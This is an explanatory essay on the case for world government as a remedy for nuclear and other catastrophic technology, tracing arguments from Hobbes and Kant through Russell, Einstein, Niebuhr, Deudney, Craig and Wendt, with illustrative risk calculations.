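# World Government as a Remedy for Catastrophic Technology: The Arguments and the Objections

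## The atomic bomb and the first case for world government, 1945 to the 1950s

World government is the idea of uniting all of humankind under one political authority. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) recounts, Dante argued in the early fourteenth century that two rulers of equal rank have no judge between them, so only a universal monarch could settle their quarrels. For centuries the case rested on religion, the unity of mankind or a general hatred of war. After August 1945 a more specific argument became prominent: weapons had become so destructive that a world of separately armed states would sooner or later wreck itself, and only an authority above those states could prevent it. Later writers have applied versions of this argument to hydrogen bombs, engineered diseases and artificial intelligence. Critics have replied that nobody could build such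 an authority, that the world can do without one, or that it would be worse than the danger.

### Sovereignty, anarchy and the security dilemma

A state is sovereign when its government holds supreme legal and coercive authority over a territory and the people in it. Sovereign states have no superior, a condition that scholars of international relations call anarchy. The term does not mean chaos. States under anarchy trade, sign treaties and mostly keep them, but they have no higher authority to appeal to when another state breaks one.

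In 1950 the German-born American political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" for the most troublesome consequence of anarchy among states. Suppose two neighbouring states own a hundred tanks each and neither government wants a war. One government buys twenty more, in case it has misjudged the other. The second government now sees 120 tanks, which could be used for invasion as well as defence. It cannot be sure of its neighbour's intentions, so it buys forty. The first government now faces 140 tanks and has more reason for its original suspicion. Both have spent money and become less safe, though neither meant any harm. A mutual promise to stop would help only if each trusted the other to keep it, and no third party can enforce it.

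Proposed remedies differ in how much power they would take from states. The political scientist Alexander Wendt defines a world state as a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organized violence. World government is a broader term for any central political authority over the whole world, even one that lacks some features of a state. Global governance means the rules and institutions through which states coordinate, such as the World Trade Organization or the UN Security Council, and need not amount to a government. The European Union shows how far governance can go without becoming a state. Its members have given common institutions considerable authority but kept decisions on security and defence, so the Union could not stop Britain, then a member, from joining the war in Iraq, as Craig (2008) points out in *The Resurgent Idea of World Government*.

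### Hobbes and Kant on a power above states

The argument that anarchy gives people a reason to form a government comes from the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who imagined in *Leviathan* (1651) people living without any common power over them. Even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by stealth or with allies. Nobody can count on the restraint of others, so striking first is often prudent even for someone who would rather be left alone. People also have little reason to farm or build when anyone may take what they produce. Each person therefore has a reason to give up the private use of force if the others do the same, and to accept a sovereign strong enough to punish anyone who cheats.

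Hobbes did not extend the argument from people to states. He thought that states protect their subjects' work, so anarchy among states does not produce "that misery, which accompanies the Liberty of particular men". He also considered leagues between states lawful, and profitable for as long as they last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies his position as the first statement of the argument that a world state is unnecessary. But that argument depends on a state being able to keep foreign violence away from most of its people most of the time.

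In the next century the Abbé de Saint-Pierre, a French writer, proposed that the princes of Europe form a permanent federation and make war on any member that defied it. Jean-Jacques Rousseau thought the plan perfectly rational but did not expect anyone to adopt it. He argued that sovereigns would never agree, so only a revolution could create the federation, and the revolution might do more harm at once than the federation would prevent for ages. This objection to the means of creating a federation became much stronger in the atomic age.

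Immanuel Kant took the analogy between people and states further than Hobbes had. Kant thought reason ultimately points toward a world republic, but *Perpetual Peace* (1795) recommended a weaker federation of free states for the world as it was. The federation would secure its members' freedom without acquiring any state-like power itself. Each member was to have a republican constitution, because a ruler whose subjects have no say can easily go to war. Members would also owe foreigners hospitality, which meant a right to visit but not to settle or conquer.

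Kant had two reasons for preferring this to a merger of nations under one power. A world government might be too weak to govern, because laws lose their force as a government extends its range, or it might be so strong that it became a "soulless despotism". Kant thought the second danger would lead to the first. The despotism would crush "the germs of goodness" and then collapse into anarchy, so people would lose their freedom and still have wars. Craig argues that tyranny would be worse under a world government than in a single state, because there would be no foreign powers to bring down the tyrant, help rebels or take in people fleeing persecution.

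### What the bomb changed

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell began *The Atomic Bomb* (1945) three days after the destruction of Hiroshima, and learned of the bombing of Nagasaki while writing it. He expected that if both sides used such bombs in the next war, every large city would disappear, along with the laboratories and the seats of government, leaving small farming communities like those of the Dark Ages. Hobbes had relied on the fact that states protect the work of their subjects. A state that cannot keep its cities standing no longer does so, and its subjects are then in much the same position as Hobbes's people without a sovereign.

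Albert Einstein, who had favoured world government before the war, reached the same conclusion by a slightly different route. In *Control of Atomic Bomb*, a newspaper reprint of his *Atlantic Monthly* article of late 1945, he argued that the bomb had made an old problem more urgent rather than creating a new one. He thought war was certain to come as long as there were sovereign nations with great power, though nobody could say when, and atomic bombs had multiplied what it would destroy. Only a government above the nations, holding all major military force, could remove the cause. He thought an atomic war might kill about two-thirds of humanity, but that the survivors could rebuild. Two years later he thought that little civilization would survive.

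The argument depends mostly on its first step, which is less extravagant than it sounds. If the chance of a great war is one per cent every year, the chance of avoiding one is about 37 per cent over a century and about 5 per cent over three centuries. A small risk that never goes away therefore becomes a near certainty over time. The step fails only if something other than world government can bring the yearly risk close to zero and keep it there.

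According to The Spectator (1947), Russell dismissed resolutions against using the bomb as futile in a speech in December 1947. International inspection might stop states from making atomic weapons in peacetime, he argued, but not once a war had begun. He therefore demanded a world government with a monopoly of the major weapons. In the 1945 article he had already sketched what this required: an international authority with the sole right to make atomic bombs, control of all uranium, possession of every existing bomb and factory, and enough troops to guard them. He expected such an authority to be irresistible and to face nothing worse than an occasional brief revolt.

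Einstein went into more detail about how to begin. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union would commit all their military strength to the new government, and the United States would promise it the secret of the bomb. The Soviet Union, as the only one of the three without the secret, would write the first draft of the constitution, which might reduce its distrust. Smaller nations could join or stay out. The government would have power over all military matters, and it could intervene in countries where a minority oppressed the majority and so created the instability that leads to war. Einstein gave Argentina and Spain as examples. He conceded that a minority ruled the Soviet Union too, but did not regard its internal conditions as a threat to world peace. That exemption is hard to defend on principle, but it was needed to get the Soviet Union to join. It was an early example of how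 a world government formed by agreement has to accept its most powerful founders more or less as they are.

Einstein feared that a world government could become tyrannical, but he feared another war more. Russell appealed to history, claiming in *Unpopular Essays* that government of some sort has almost always come first and attempts to reconcile it with personal liberty have come later (quoted in the BRS Quarterly, a periodical devoted to Russell). The precedent is weaker than it looks, because the kings who slowly gave way to parliaments had foreign rivals and subjects who could sometimes leave, and a world government would remove both checks.

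For a few years these ideas had a substantial following. Einstein chaired the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, which set out in 1947 to raise a million dollars for public education about nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists produced a cheap paperback called *One World or None*, according to Teaching Social Studies' *Einstein’s Postwar Campaign to Save the World from Nuclear Destruction*. The United World Federalists, an American organization founded in 1947, wanted to turn the United Nations into a federation with power to control armaments. As late as 1950, according to Craig, a Senate subcommittee was considering motions in favour of world federalism, and *Reader's Digest* was serializing a book by Emery Reves, one of the movement's best-known advocates.

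### Proceeding without the Soviet Union, or threatening it

By 1947 the Soviet government had turned down the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, and rejected any supranational authority on principle. In *Atomic War or Peace*, Einstein (1947) proposed inviting the Soviet Union to join a world government and, if it refused, forming one without it. Member nations would pool their armed forces and keep only local police. The pooled force would station soldiers away from their home regions, as the Austro-Hungarian Empire had done. The people of each country would elect its representatives by secret ballot. To show that it was not an alliance against Russia, the organization would keep no military secrets and admit Soviet observers to every session. Einstein admitted that he saw great peril in the plan. Because he would not allow members to secede, he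 also accepted a risk of civil war.

Russell was ready to go further. In August 1945 he had called his own scheme utopian, because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would pool its weapons. He saw a less desirable alternative, in which the Americans would use their temporary superiority to force every country not closely allied with them to disarm. He thought this might require one or two short wars, and he doubted that the American government would do it.

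Many later writers have concluded that Russell called for a preventive war on the Soviet Union. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, examined more than a dozen of Russell's public statements from 1945 to 1948 and found that he never said the West should simply attack. From 1945 to 1947 Russell said that the West should threaten war unless the Soviet government accepted international control, and that the Soviet government would probably give in. He became less sure in 1948, after the communist coup in Czechoslovakia. In a private letter that May he still endorsed the threat, but wrote that he did not think "the Russians will yield without war". For Perkins, the morality of the threat depends on whether Russell expected it to work, and he treats this letter as Russell's only lapse.

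That expectation matters less to the logic of the policy than Perkins suggests. Let p be the chance that the Soviet government yields, E the harm of an early war fought while only the West has the bomb, q the chance of a later war if the West does nothing, and L the harm of that later war, with atomic bombs on both sides. Threatening is the better choice when

(1 − p) × E < q × L.

Russell put q close to one because he thought war would come eventually under any policy short of world government or surrender. He took E to be small compared with L. On these assumptions the inequality holds even when p is near zero, so the reasoning behind his hopeful public statements also supports the conclusion of his grim private letter. Russell accepted this in 1959, when he told an interviewer that nobody can make threats without being prepared to have the bluff called.

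The other numbers are the weak points. Perkins grants that Russell was wrong about how winnable an early nuclear war would have been, so E was larger than Russell supposed. The value of q was a guess. Perkins notes that the choice between a small war now, a big war later and submission left out peaceful coexistence, which is roughly what happened. The inequality also leaves out what sort of government would result. Einstein thought that a world government set up by the victor of a war could last only through "the permanent militarization of the human race".

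The two men argued the matter by letter in November 1947. Blitz (2000), in *Russell, Einstein and the Philosophy of Non-Absolute Pacifism*, reconstructs the exchange from Einstein's notes on one of Russell's articles. Einstein thought the American terms for atomic control were one-sided and Soviet fears of Western inspectors were understandable. He also warned that publishing Russell's account of Soviet intentions would make a preventive war more likely. Russell replied that the only hope for peace, a slender one, lay in "frightening Russia". Russell saw that no agreement was coming, and Einstein saw that trying to force one would create a severe security dilemma, because a government that expects an ultimatum has a strong reason to build its own bomb faster.

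The American political writer James Burnham titled one chapter of *The Struggle for the World* (1947) "World Government or World Empire?" He argued that a world state could arise only through imperial conquest.

### Niebuhr and Morgenthau on government and community

Reinhold Niebuhr, an American Protestant theologian and a founder of political realism, thought that world federalists were wrong to put government before community. Niebuhr (1942) had already criticized both the idealists who wanted a single global government after the war and the realists who doubted that one was possible. He returned to the subject in March 1946 in the essay "The Myth of World Government". As Lovin explains in *Grand Illusions and Modest Proposal*, Niebuhr argued that federalists pictured nations signing a contract to create a government, on the model of the American constitution, but that real communities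 had "a long history of organic cohesion" before anyone wrote a contract for them. The world had no such history. Niebuhr added that much of the enthusiasm for world government was openly anti-Russian, which fits badly with a project meant to unite mankind.

In "The Illusion of World Government" (1949), Niebuhr reduced his case against world government to two propositions. The first was that nobody can create a government by fiat, except perhaps by imposing a tyranny. The second, more important one was that a government has only limited power to bind a community together once it exists. A federalist could grant that there was no world community yet but argue that common laws, courts and elections would produce one. Niebuhr denied that they could do enough to produce it. Without a community under it, a world government would have to hold itself together by authoritarian means, so he considered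 the project dangerous as well as impractical.

Not all of Niebuhr's fellow Protestants saw a choice between world government and world community. In April 1946 the American churchman Richard Fagley published an article, *World Government vs. World Community*, that described pooling sovereignty and sharing moral principles as long-term aims of the churches. That leaves open which has to come first, and the historical record does not settle it. Craig objects that states have historically formed when warring groups with different cultures came together under a larger authority. This counts against any claim that a community must be complete before government begins. But a lot of those mergers happened by conquest, and conquering the world in the atomic age would be the catastrophe that world government was supposed to prevent.

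Hans Morgenthau, a German-born scholar whose textbook shaped the American study of international relations, accepted both sides of the dispute. *Hans Morgenthau and the World State* (Speer, 1968) summarizes his view that permanent peace requires a world state, a world state requires a world community, and a sense of world community cannot develop until statesmen ease the tensions between nations through wise diplomacy. His practical advice was therefore old-fashioned diplomacy, with a world state as a distant result. But if the yearly risk of war is substantial, war may break out before a community that needs a century or two to grow has had that time.

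Herz described the other half of the realists' predicament in a 1957 article, "Rise and Demise of the Territorial State". He argued that people give their loyalty to whatever unit can protect them, and that military technology decides which unit that is. Gunpowder made the castle useless, and protection passed to larger states with a "hard shell" of armies and fortresses along their borders. Economic blockade, ideological propaganda and bombing from the air had been weakening that shell since the start of the century. Nuclear weapons made it useless, since an enemy could now destroy the centre of a country without first defeating its army. Hobbes had exempted states from the need for a common sovereign because they could protect their subjects, and in Herz's view they no longer could. But a unit's failure to protect its people does not mean that anything will replace it.

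Craig writes that by around 1960, Niebuhr and Morgenthau had both concluded that the nuclear revolution made a world state logically necessary. Neither could say how to create one when the United States and the Soviet Union would never agree to it.

### Why the movement faded

Serious talk of world government largely disappeared in the 1950s, mainly because of the Cold War. Soviet leaders denounced every Western plan as an attempt to impose "American monopolistic capitalism" on the world, and some looked forward to a socialist world state instead. They saw proposals to start with a union of democracies as another anti-Soviet bloc. The bomb had made world government look necessary, but it was also an obstacle because it made being the first to disarm very risky. Craig asks what state would have trusted a world government while other sovereign nations had atomic bombs or could soon build them.

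After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, the short, one-sided war Russell had envisioned was no longer possible, and he moved toward coexistence. In 1955 he issued a manifesto with Einstein, who had signed it shortly before his death, and nine other scientists. The manifesto asked governments to acknowledge publicly that a world war could not further their purposes and to settle their disputes peacefully. It did not make world government a condition for peace.

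Deterrence offered an answer to Einstein's claim that war was sure to come. Once each superpower had enough weapons to absorb an attack and still destroy the attacker, neither could gain by striking first. Strategists called this mutual assured destruction. The division into two blocs seemed to help, since each superpower had one main opponent to watch and could usually restrain its allies. Fear of retaliation would keep the peace without a world government, so no state had to surrender its sovereignty. Craig doubts that the arrangement was ever as safe as it looked, because the two sides came close to nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, on an issue that did not touch the basic security of either. But as the years passed without a nuclear war, the federalists' warnings sounded less urgent. In 1968 Herz himself withdrew the forecast he had made in his 1957 article, because he now thought the territorial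 state would last.

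## Deudney and Craig revive the nuclear argument, 1995 to 2019

Daniel Deudney, an American political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, took up the argument that Herz had abandoned. It had survived in philosophy, where Gregory Kavka examined what he called the Nuclear World Government Argument in *Nuclear Weapons and World Government* (1987). That argument applies Hobbes's reasoning about individuals to states with nuclear weapons. Deudney tried to go beyond this analogy and explain how large a political unit has to be to keep people safe at a given stage of technology, first in a series of articles from 1995 onward and then in the book *Bounding Power* (2007).

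### How technology sets the scale of protection

Deudney starts from "violence interdependence", his term for how easily groups can do each other serious harm. It depends on how much destruction their weapons can cause and how quickly an attacker can reach the target. Two tribes with spears on opposite sides of a mountain range can live in anarchy, with no common authority, because neither can do much harm to the other. Anarchy becomes dangerous if they live in the same valley and have better weapons, because either could then wipe out the other overnight.

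As weapons became more powerful and travelled further, people could easily destroy one another over larger areas, and only larger political units could protect them. Gunpowder favoured territorial states over castles, as Herz had argued. Craig, in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma* (2019), follows Deudney's account through the Second World War, when industrial warfare overwhelmed states of European size and left two continental superpowers dominant. Nuclear missiles then made even the superpowers easy to destroy. They can reach any place on Earth in less than an hour, so a large territory no longer gives much protection. Deudney (2024), in *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*, compares the older states to billiard balls, which can collide without breaking, and nuclear-age states to eggs.

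On this pattern, the next unit would have to cover the whole planet. Deudney thinks people need such a unit but may not get one. Deudney (2016), in *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future*, explained that the two usual ways of forming a larger state are closed. The first was conquest by the strongest group, but nuclear weapons make countries easier to destroy and much harder to conquer. The second was fear of a common enemy, and humanity as a whole has none. States may therefore stay in anarchy until a nuclear war happens. Deudney once hoped that the use of a nuclear weapon would shock governments into reform, but by 2016 he thought it might just as easily lead to more arms racing and nuclear use. Wendt (2003), in *Why a World State Is Inevitable*, borrowed Deudney's link between technology and the scale of states but drew the stronger conclusion that a world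 state is inevitable.

Deudney's caution is justified, and it also weakens one of his arguments. According to *The Resurgent Idea of World Government*, he would be surprised if states did not merge at the planetary level, as smaller units have before. But if most of those earlier mergers needed a conqueror or an outside enemy, they provide little evidence that states will merge into a world government.

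### Whether deterrence already solves the problem

None of this matters much if nuclear-armed states are already safe from one another. The American theorist Kenneth Waltz thought they mostly were, as long as each had a second-strike arsenal, one that could still retaliate after an attack. Leaders used to start wars because they might win, and they could often survive losing. But "in a nuclear world, one is uncertain about surviving or being annihilated", Waltz wrote in a passage quoted in Diskaya's *Kenneth Waltz's Thermonuclear Dilemma*. He therefore expected such states to avoid any war that might turn nuclear, and he even welcomed the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries. Most nuclear governments want to keep the number of nuclear-armed states small and support deterrence with arms control, but they agree with Waltz that deterrence works without a world government.

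Diskaya points out in E-International Relations that Waltz had written in 1959 that "war will be perpetually associated with the existence of separate sovereign states". Someone can consistently expect wars to continue under anarchy and nuclear powers to avoid all-out wars with each other. But on that view, deterrence only makes nuclear war unlikely in any given year, and Craig argues that this is not enough.

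Craig considers nuclear war the deepest argument for world government, deeper than those from climate change or terrorism, because the danger lasts as long as sovereign states have nuclear arsenals. A warning system may fail, a leader may panic, or a third country may provoke a response. In *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* he quotes the novelist Martin Amis, who wrote that deterrence "can't last out the necessary timespan", which is roughly from now until the death of the sun. Craig does not expect technology to help, because an attacker can get past missile defences with decoys, jamming or more missiles, and no government planning a disarming first strike could be sure of hitting every enemy weapon.

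Even if the chance of a nuclear war is only 0.5 per cent a year, a purely illustrative rate, the chance of at least one over a century is

1 − (1 − 0.005)^100 ≈ 0.39,

or about 39 per cent. Nobody knows the real rate, and Deudney describes the likelihood of deterrence failure as essentially unanswerable. The peace since 1945 does not tell us much. At 0.5 per cent a year, the chance of getting through eighty years without a nuclear war is about 67 per cent. Even at 2 per cent a year it is about 20 per cent. So the record counts against very high rates, but it is compatible with rates that would be alarming over a few centuries.

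Deudney looks for better evidence in the history of accidents and crises. Records released in recent decades indicate that the Cuban missile crisis came much closer to nuclear use than people thought, and that luck had a lot to do with the outcome. There have also been accidents with the weapons and their control systems. A follower of Waltz can reply that Kennedy and Khrushchev drew back from war out of fear, which is how deterrence should work. That reply is fair for deliberate escalation but much weaker for false alarms, since a leader who believes missiles are already on their way may see no reason to hold back.

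Climate research has a similarly mixed effect on the argument. In the 1980s, scientists calculated that soot from burning cities could block enough sunlight to cause a "nuclear winter" and ruin harvests for years. This makes nuclear war worse than the early world federalists knew. It also means that a large attack could be suicidal even if the victim never fired back, which gives a sane leader another reason not to launch one but does nothing to prevent a launch by mistake.

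I think the weakest part of the long-run argument is the assumption that the yearly risk stays constant.

If governments began with an annual risk of 0.5 per cent and halved it every 25 years, the total risk over all future time would be only about 17 per cent. Some scholars think the risk could fall in roughly this way if people came to regard nuclear weapons as they now regard the slave trade. Craig replies that people could later change their minds again. The same arithmetic applies to a world government, which could break down in a civil war in any year. In an interview with E-International Relations, Craig said that anyone unwilling to accept world government should admit to being "OK with eventually exterminating ourselves". That conclusion is hasty, because someone may reject world government after comparing its risks with those of deterrence.

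### A union of mutual restraint

Deudney agrees with Craig that deterrence is not safe enough, but he does not want a world state, because he thinks people need protection from their own governments as well as from foreign ones. He shares Kant's fear of a worldwide despotism. He draws on an older tradition of republican thinkers who worried about both dangers. John Locke, for example, thought a person was much worse off facing the arbitrary power of one man who commands 100,000 than that of 100,000 separate men.

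Realists usually present a choice between anarchy, where nobody is in charge, and hierarchy, where somebody is. In *The Philadelphian system* (1995), Deudney described a third arrangement, which he called "negarchy". The members of a negarchy have the authority to stop one another from acting, but none can command the rest. The separation of powers inside a republic works this way. A president who needs money for a war has to get it from the legislature, which can refuse even though it has no army of its own.

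Deudney sees arms control as the beginning of the same thing between states. In an ordinary arms treaty, each government gives up some ability to attack and gains some ability to monitor the others. *Bounding Power* goes further and suggests giving a global agency part of the launch codes for nuclear weapons, which it would release only when certain conditions were met. Neither a president nor the agency could launch alone. This would also restore a check inside each country. Deudney considers present command arrangements despotic, even in democracies, because they leave so much to so few people.

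Deudney thinks such a union could stay small because it would have no foreign enemies. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* endorses this answer to Kant's fear of tyranny, on the grounds that governments have long used outside threats to justify heavy taxes, conscription and the suppression of dissent, and a world government could not plausibly do so. But rulers have also used rebels and traitors to justify these measures, and an authority that searched for hidden warheads would always have possible enemies at home.

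### The American union of 1787 to 1861

Deudney's historical example is the United States between the drafting of the Constitution in Philadelphia and the Civil War. He does not count the union as a full state, because the member states had their own militias and it therefore lacked a monopoly of legitimate violence. But it was more than an alliance, because the member states had given up too much of their independence.

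The founders wanted to avoid both war and despotism. Separate American states would probably have raised armies against one another, as European states did, and those armies could have threatened liberty at home. Union removed the reason for them. To keep the union from becoming despotic, the Constitution gave Congress the power to declare war and left the states largely in control of the militias. James Madison estimated in 1788 that a federal army could have at most 30,000 men, while the militias would have nearly half a million. The delegates considered having two chief executives, on the model of the Roman consuls, but settled on one because an army in the field needs a single commander. A world union would have nobody to fight, so that reason for a single executive would not apply to it.

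The example shows that such a union can exist, but it offers little reassurance that one would last. John C. Calhoun held that the peoples of the separate states had kept their sovereignty, while Daniel Webster held that it belonged to a national majority. The members could not settle the question peacefully, and The National Interest's *In Our Own Image* describes how the first American system ended in "a great war". That system had lasted 74 years. The United States and Russia have both had nuclear weapons since 1949, so nuclear rivalry has already gone slightly longer without a nuclear war.

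Deudney could answer that slavery broke the union and that a world union would not have the same quarrel. But the limits on federal power had also protected slavery. They kept the central government from becoming despotic, but also left it too weak to free people from despotism inside the member states. The members' restraint toward one another also did not extend to outsiders, as Deudney acknowledges when he mentions the union's many aggressions against Native peoples.

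A world union would also have no outside enemy, which would make it easier to limit but harder to start, since fear of foreign powers helped to bring the American states together. The state militias could check the central government because they had guns, but leaving nuclear weapons with the members of a world union would preserve the danger that the union is supposed to remove.

### Craig's case for a monopoly of weapons

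Craig, who teaches at Cardiff University, presented *Bounding Power* with some sympathy in 2008. By 2019 he was arguing that Deudney's union could not work. In his view, a world government might be weak in most respects, but it would have to take every nuclear weapon from existing states and be able to stop anyone from building more. Such a government would be a world state in Wendt's sense, which Craig calls Weberian after the German sociologist Max Weber.

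His main evidence comes from 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, and had very few. The Acheson-Lilienthal report, written for the American government, proposed international inspection and a gradual transfer of American atomic materials, facilities and knowledge to a United Nations commission. President Truman and his advisers backed away from it after learning about Soviet atomic spies. The Baruch Plan that replaced it would have let the United States keep its bombs until inspection was fully in place, and no country could have vetoed action against a violator. Stalin already had an atomic project, so agreeing to the plan would have invited such action against him.

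Craig takes two lessons from this. A government that disarms has to be almost certain that nobody else is cheating, because a few hidden bombs could decide a conflict. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff thought even a "99% guarantee" would not be enough. Governments also care about who will actually run an international agency, whatever its charter says, and Stalin expected the Americans to run this one.

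Craig thinks the same problem would defeat Deudney's union today. In 2012 Deudney and the political scientist John Ikenberry published a paper calling for the United States to help spread liberal democracy and strengthen global institutions. Craig argues that a nuclear order built this way would be a Pax Americana, which Russia and China would refuse to join. Without them, the union would need its own nuclear weapons, a chain of command and a foreign policy, so it would be one more hierarchical power in an anarchic world. Waiting for Russia and China to become liberal could take forever, and using American nuclear superiority to force them could start the war that everyone wants to prevent. He concludes that the great powers would have to compromise on a world state that might not be liberal, and then work out how to keep it from becoming a tyranny. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity's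 failure to establish Existential Security*, likewise faults the liberal international order for not addressing the threat of nuclear war.

The Pax Americana objection is stronger against the 2012 paper than against mutual restraint in general. By 2016 Deudney described the United States as in many ways the major obstacle to reforming the world order. The events of 1946 also count against Craig's proposal, because governments that would not trust an inspection agency had even more reason to distrust a world state that owned all the bombs. A monopoly would deal with cheating once it existed, but during the handover some states would have disarmed before others. Craig hopes that shared fear of extinction would get states through this period. If that fear is strong enough to do so, it might also be strong enough to sustain Deudney's union, which would require less of them.

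Some evidence suggests that restraint can achieve a lot without a world state. Mikhail Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan both came to want nuclear weapons abolished, and the treaties around the end of the Cold War brought large reductions. Deudney admits that much of this progress has unravelled since about 2000, and he blames governments for failing to maintain it. He may be right, but this is also Craig's point, because a restraint that a great power can drop when relations get worse is not yet the authoritative kind that Deudney's theory calls for.

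### Deudney's later design

Deudney's 2024 chapter contains a more detailed plan. Members would dismantle all deployed nuclear weapons but keep the means to rebuild some of them at isolated, heavily protected sites. The sites would be alike in every member state, and other members could inspect them. If a government rebuilt its weapons, more than one authority would have to approve any use of them. Leaders who broke the rules would face personal criminal liability in courts with universal jurisdiction. States without nuclear weapons could begin with the educational and ceremonial parts of the plan and then press the nuclear powers to join.

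Keeping the ability to rebuild partly answers the Joint Chiefs. The world's bomb-grade uranium and plutonium would roughly fill a high school gymnasium, and the material gives off detectable radiation, so a global inventory is conceivable. But one per cent of it is enough for hundreds of bombs. Under Deudney's plan, a government that had hidden some would not keep its monopoly for long, because the others could rearm. In a serious crisis, however, each government would have a reason to start rebuilding before its rivals did. Strong protection for the sites would reduce the advantage of finishing first, but probably not eliminate it.

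The union would also be a confederation with an explicit right to leave, which Einstein had refused to grant. This avoids a war over whether a member may leave, but a government preparing for aggression could withdraw lawfully and take its rebuilding capacity with it. The union would also have no central force to arrest the leader of a great power. Craig would regard these gaps as fatal, since he wants an arrangement under which no state can start a nuclear war. Deudney aims to "lengthen the fuse", so that a war takes longer to start and more people have a chance to stop it. If his union lasted a century and cut the illustrative yearly risk from 0.5 to 0.05 per cent, the risk over that century would fall from about 39 per cent to about 5 per cent.

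## Wendt's argument that a world state is inevitable, 2003 to 2015

Deudney and Craig both argued that people need some authority above states, but neither claimed that one was bound to arise. Alexander Wendt made that claim in an article of December 2003, when he taught at the University of Chicago. He argued that a world state will emerge whether or not anyone intends to create it, because rivalry between sovereign states eventually makes their sovereignty untenable. Weapons play a large part in his argument, but he does not think that fear of them could produce a world state by itself. His argument also depends on a desire for recognition, meaning a desire to be acknowledged by others as a subject with rights under law.

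### What "inevitable" means

Wendt wanted to make a teleological claim, one that explains a process by the end it is heading for. His model is the growth of an embryo or young animal. A puppy will become a dog without trying to, unless disease or death interrupts it, and a biologist who had no idea what an adult dog looks like would understand the puppy's development poorly. This is a stronger kind of claim than most political forecasts, which extend a trend. For example, someone who sees that democracies rarely fight each other, and that democracy has been spreading, may predict that war will become rarer, but the prediction holds only if democracy keeps spreading, which nothing guarantees.

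Scientists have distrusted teleology since the seventeenth century, partly because it seems to imply that the future causes the present. Wendt denies that it must imply this, and he builds his version from more familiar ideas, including self-organization, in which individuals following local rules produce a pattern that nobody planned. In 1971, for example, the economist Thomas Schelling modelled an all-white neighbourhood whose families differed in how many black neighbours they would accept. A few families leave when the first black family moves in, more leave when the second does, and the neighbourhood ends up entirely black, although almost none of the white families had objected to living in a mixed one.

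The other part is the effect of a system's structure on its members. Wendt's example is Kenneth Waltz's theory of the balance of power. States that fail to balance against stronger rivals disappear, so eventually only states that balance are left, whatever their leaders intended. Local decisions drive change in the system, while its structure determines which outcomes can last.

Wendt takes the word "attractor" from the study of such systems, where it means a condition that a system settles into and then sustains. A marble rolling down a rough slope may come to rest in several shallow hollows, but a knock can dislodge it from any of them, and it stays put only at the bottom. Wendt thinks that each form of anarchy is like one of the hollows and that a world state is like the bottom. States can get there by many routes and can stall or go backwards for a long time, but he claims that they have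 no other permanent resting place.

This claim is more modest than the word "inevitable" suggests. In a note, Wendt concedes that a shock from outside the system, such as an asteroid, a plague or an ecological collapse, could stop the process, just as an organism can die before it matures. Nuclear war is not on his list and would not belong there, because he thinks competition between states within the system makes weapons so destructive. States could therefore wipe themselves out with the same weapons that are supposed to push them together. A world state can prevent a catastrophe only if it forms first, and nothing in Wendt's theory implies that it will.

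Wendt's guesses about timing have varied. In his draft of January 2003, he guessed that a world state would emerge within 100 years. The published article gives "100–200(?) years", and he repeated that range in a later talk. Wendt insists that nothing in the theory depends on the number. However, he also advises governments to accept international law and join multilateral institutions early, so that they can get the best deal available in the emerging global constitution, and he grants that this advice makes sense only if the world state is not too far off to matter for policy.

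The lack of a date also makes the theory hard to test. A biologist can watch thousands of puppies grow up, but there is only one international system, and it is still developing. Wendt suggests studying whether political units have merged over the centuries, how existing states formed, and how competing states behave in computer simulations. He admits that none of this evidence would be decisive.

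### What would count as a world state

Wendt deliberately chose a demanding definition of a state, because it would be easy to prove a world state inevitable if the United Nations counted as one. Under his definition, a state must have a monopoly on legitimate violence. This requires that the people who control the armed forces act as a team and that those who live under them accept their rule as right, so a gang that rules by terror alone is not a state. A state must also have the exclusive right to enforce the law, and its members must identify with it enough to act together.

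Three things would have to change before the world met this definition. States would have to stop seeing one another as physical threats and expect to settle disputes peacefully. They would have to treat a threat to one as a threat to all. Finally, they would have to accept a procedure for making binding decisions about their combined forces, which means giving up sovereignty over security. Wendt expects looser arrangements, such as a federation of sovereign states, to be temporary because they leave great powers free to use force without answering to anyone.

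A world state could still look very different from a national government. Its members could run their own economies, cultures and local politics. They could keep national armies, which would carry out enforcement on behalf of the whole, and the state would not need a single leader with the final word. Wendt thought that the European Union was already close to meeting his requirements for one region, and that a completed version covering the whole globe would be a world state. That was a generous view of the Union, because its members had kept control over the use of organized force, which is central to his definition of a state.

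### Why costlier war is not enough

Wendt accepts Deudney's claim that more destructive weapons require larger political units. But while Deudney treats new technology as coming from outside the system of states, Wendt argues that anarchy produces it. A government that cannot trust its neighbours wants better weapons as well as more of them, because a technical lead may win a war. Its rivals then have to copy the new weapons or risk defeat, so the minimum any state needs to be safe keeps rising. Each round makes war more destructive and increases the advantage of organizing security on a larger scale.

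Two points from Gregory Kavka's *Nuclear Weapons and World Government* convinced Wendt that this is not enough to make a world state inevitable.

Kavka first argues that deterrence leaves states better off than the individuals in Hobbes's state of nature. A person who kills a sleeping neighbour may well survive and profit, but a government that attacks a well-armed nuclear power cannot expect its country to survive. States may therefore prefer a nuclear standoff to surrendering their sovereignty, as the United States and the Soviet Union did.

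Kavka also pointed out that Hobbes was writing for people who already had a government, and wanted to convince them to obey it by describing life without it. Convincing people who have no government to create one is much harder. Once there are police, I can keep my promise not to attack you without worrying that you will break yours. Before there are police, we might both be better off disarmed, but whichever of us disarms first is at the other's mercy. Wendt adds that the sovereign's own soldiers and police have the same problem, since they are armed and have no higher power to protect them from one another. Hobbes cannot appeal to the sovereign's authority to solve this problem, because that authority depends on the monopoly of force that people are still trying to establish.

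The second point is the more serious objection to the traditional case for world government. Russell, Einstein and Craig all described the benefits of a global authority that already controls the weapons, but those benefits don't explain why any government would take the first step. The failure of the Baruch Plan is a good example of what Kavka meant. Wendt concludes that the argument from weapons wrongly assumes that the same self-interested actors exist before and after a state forms. He thinks a theory of the world state has to explain how people come to include everyone in what they mean by "we".

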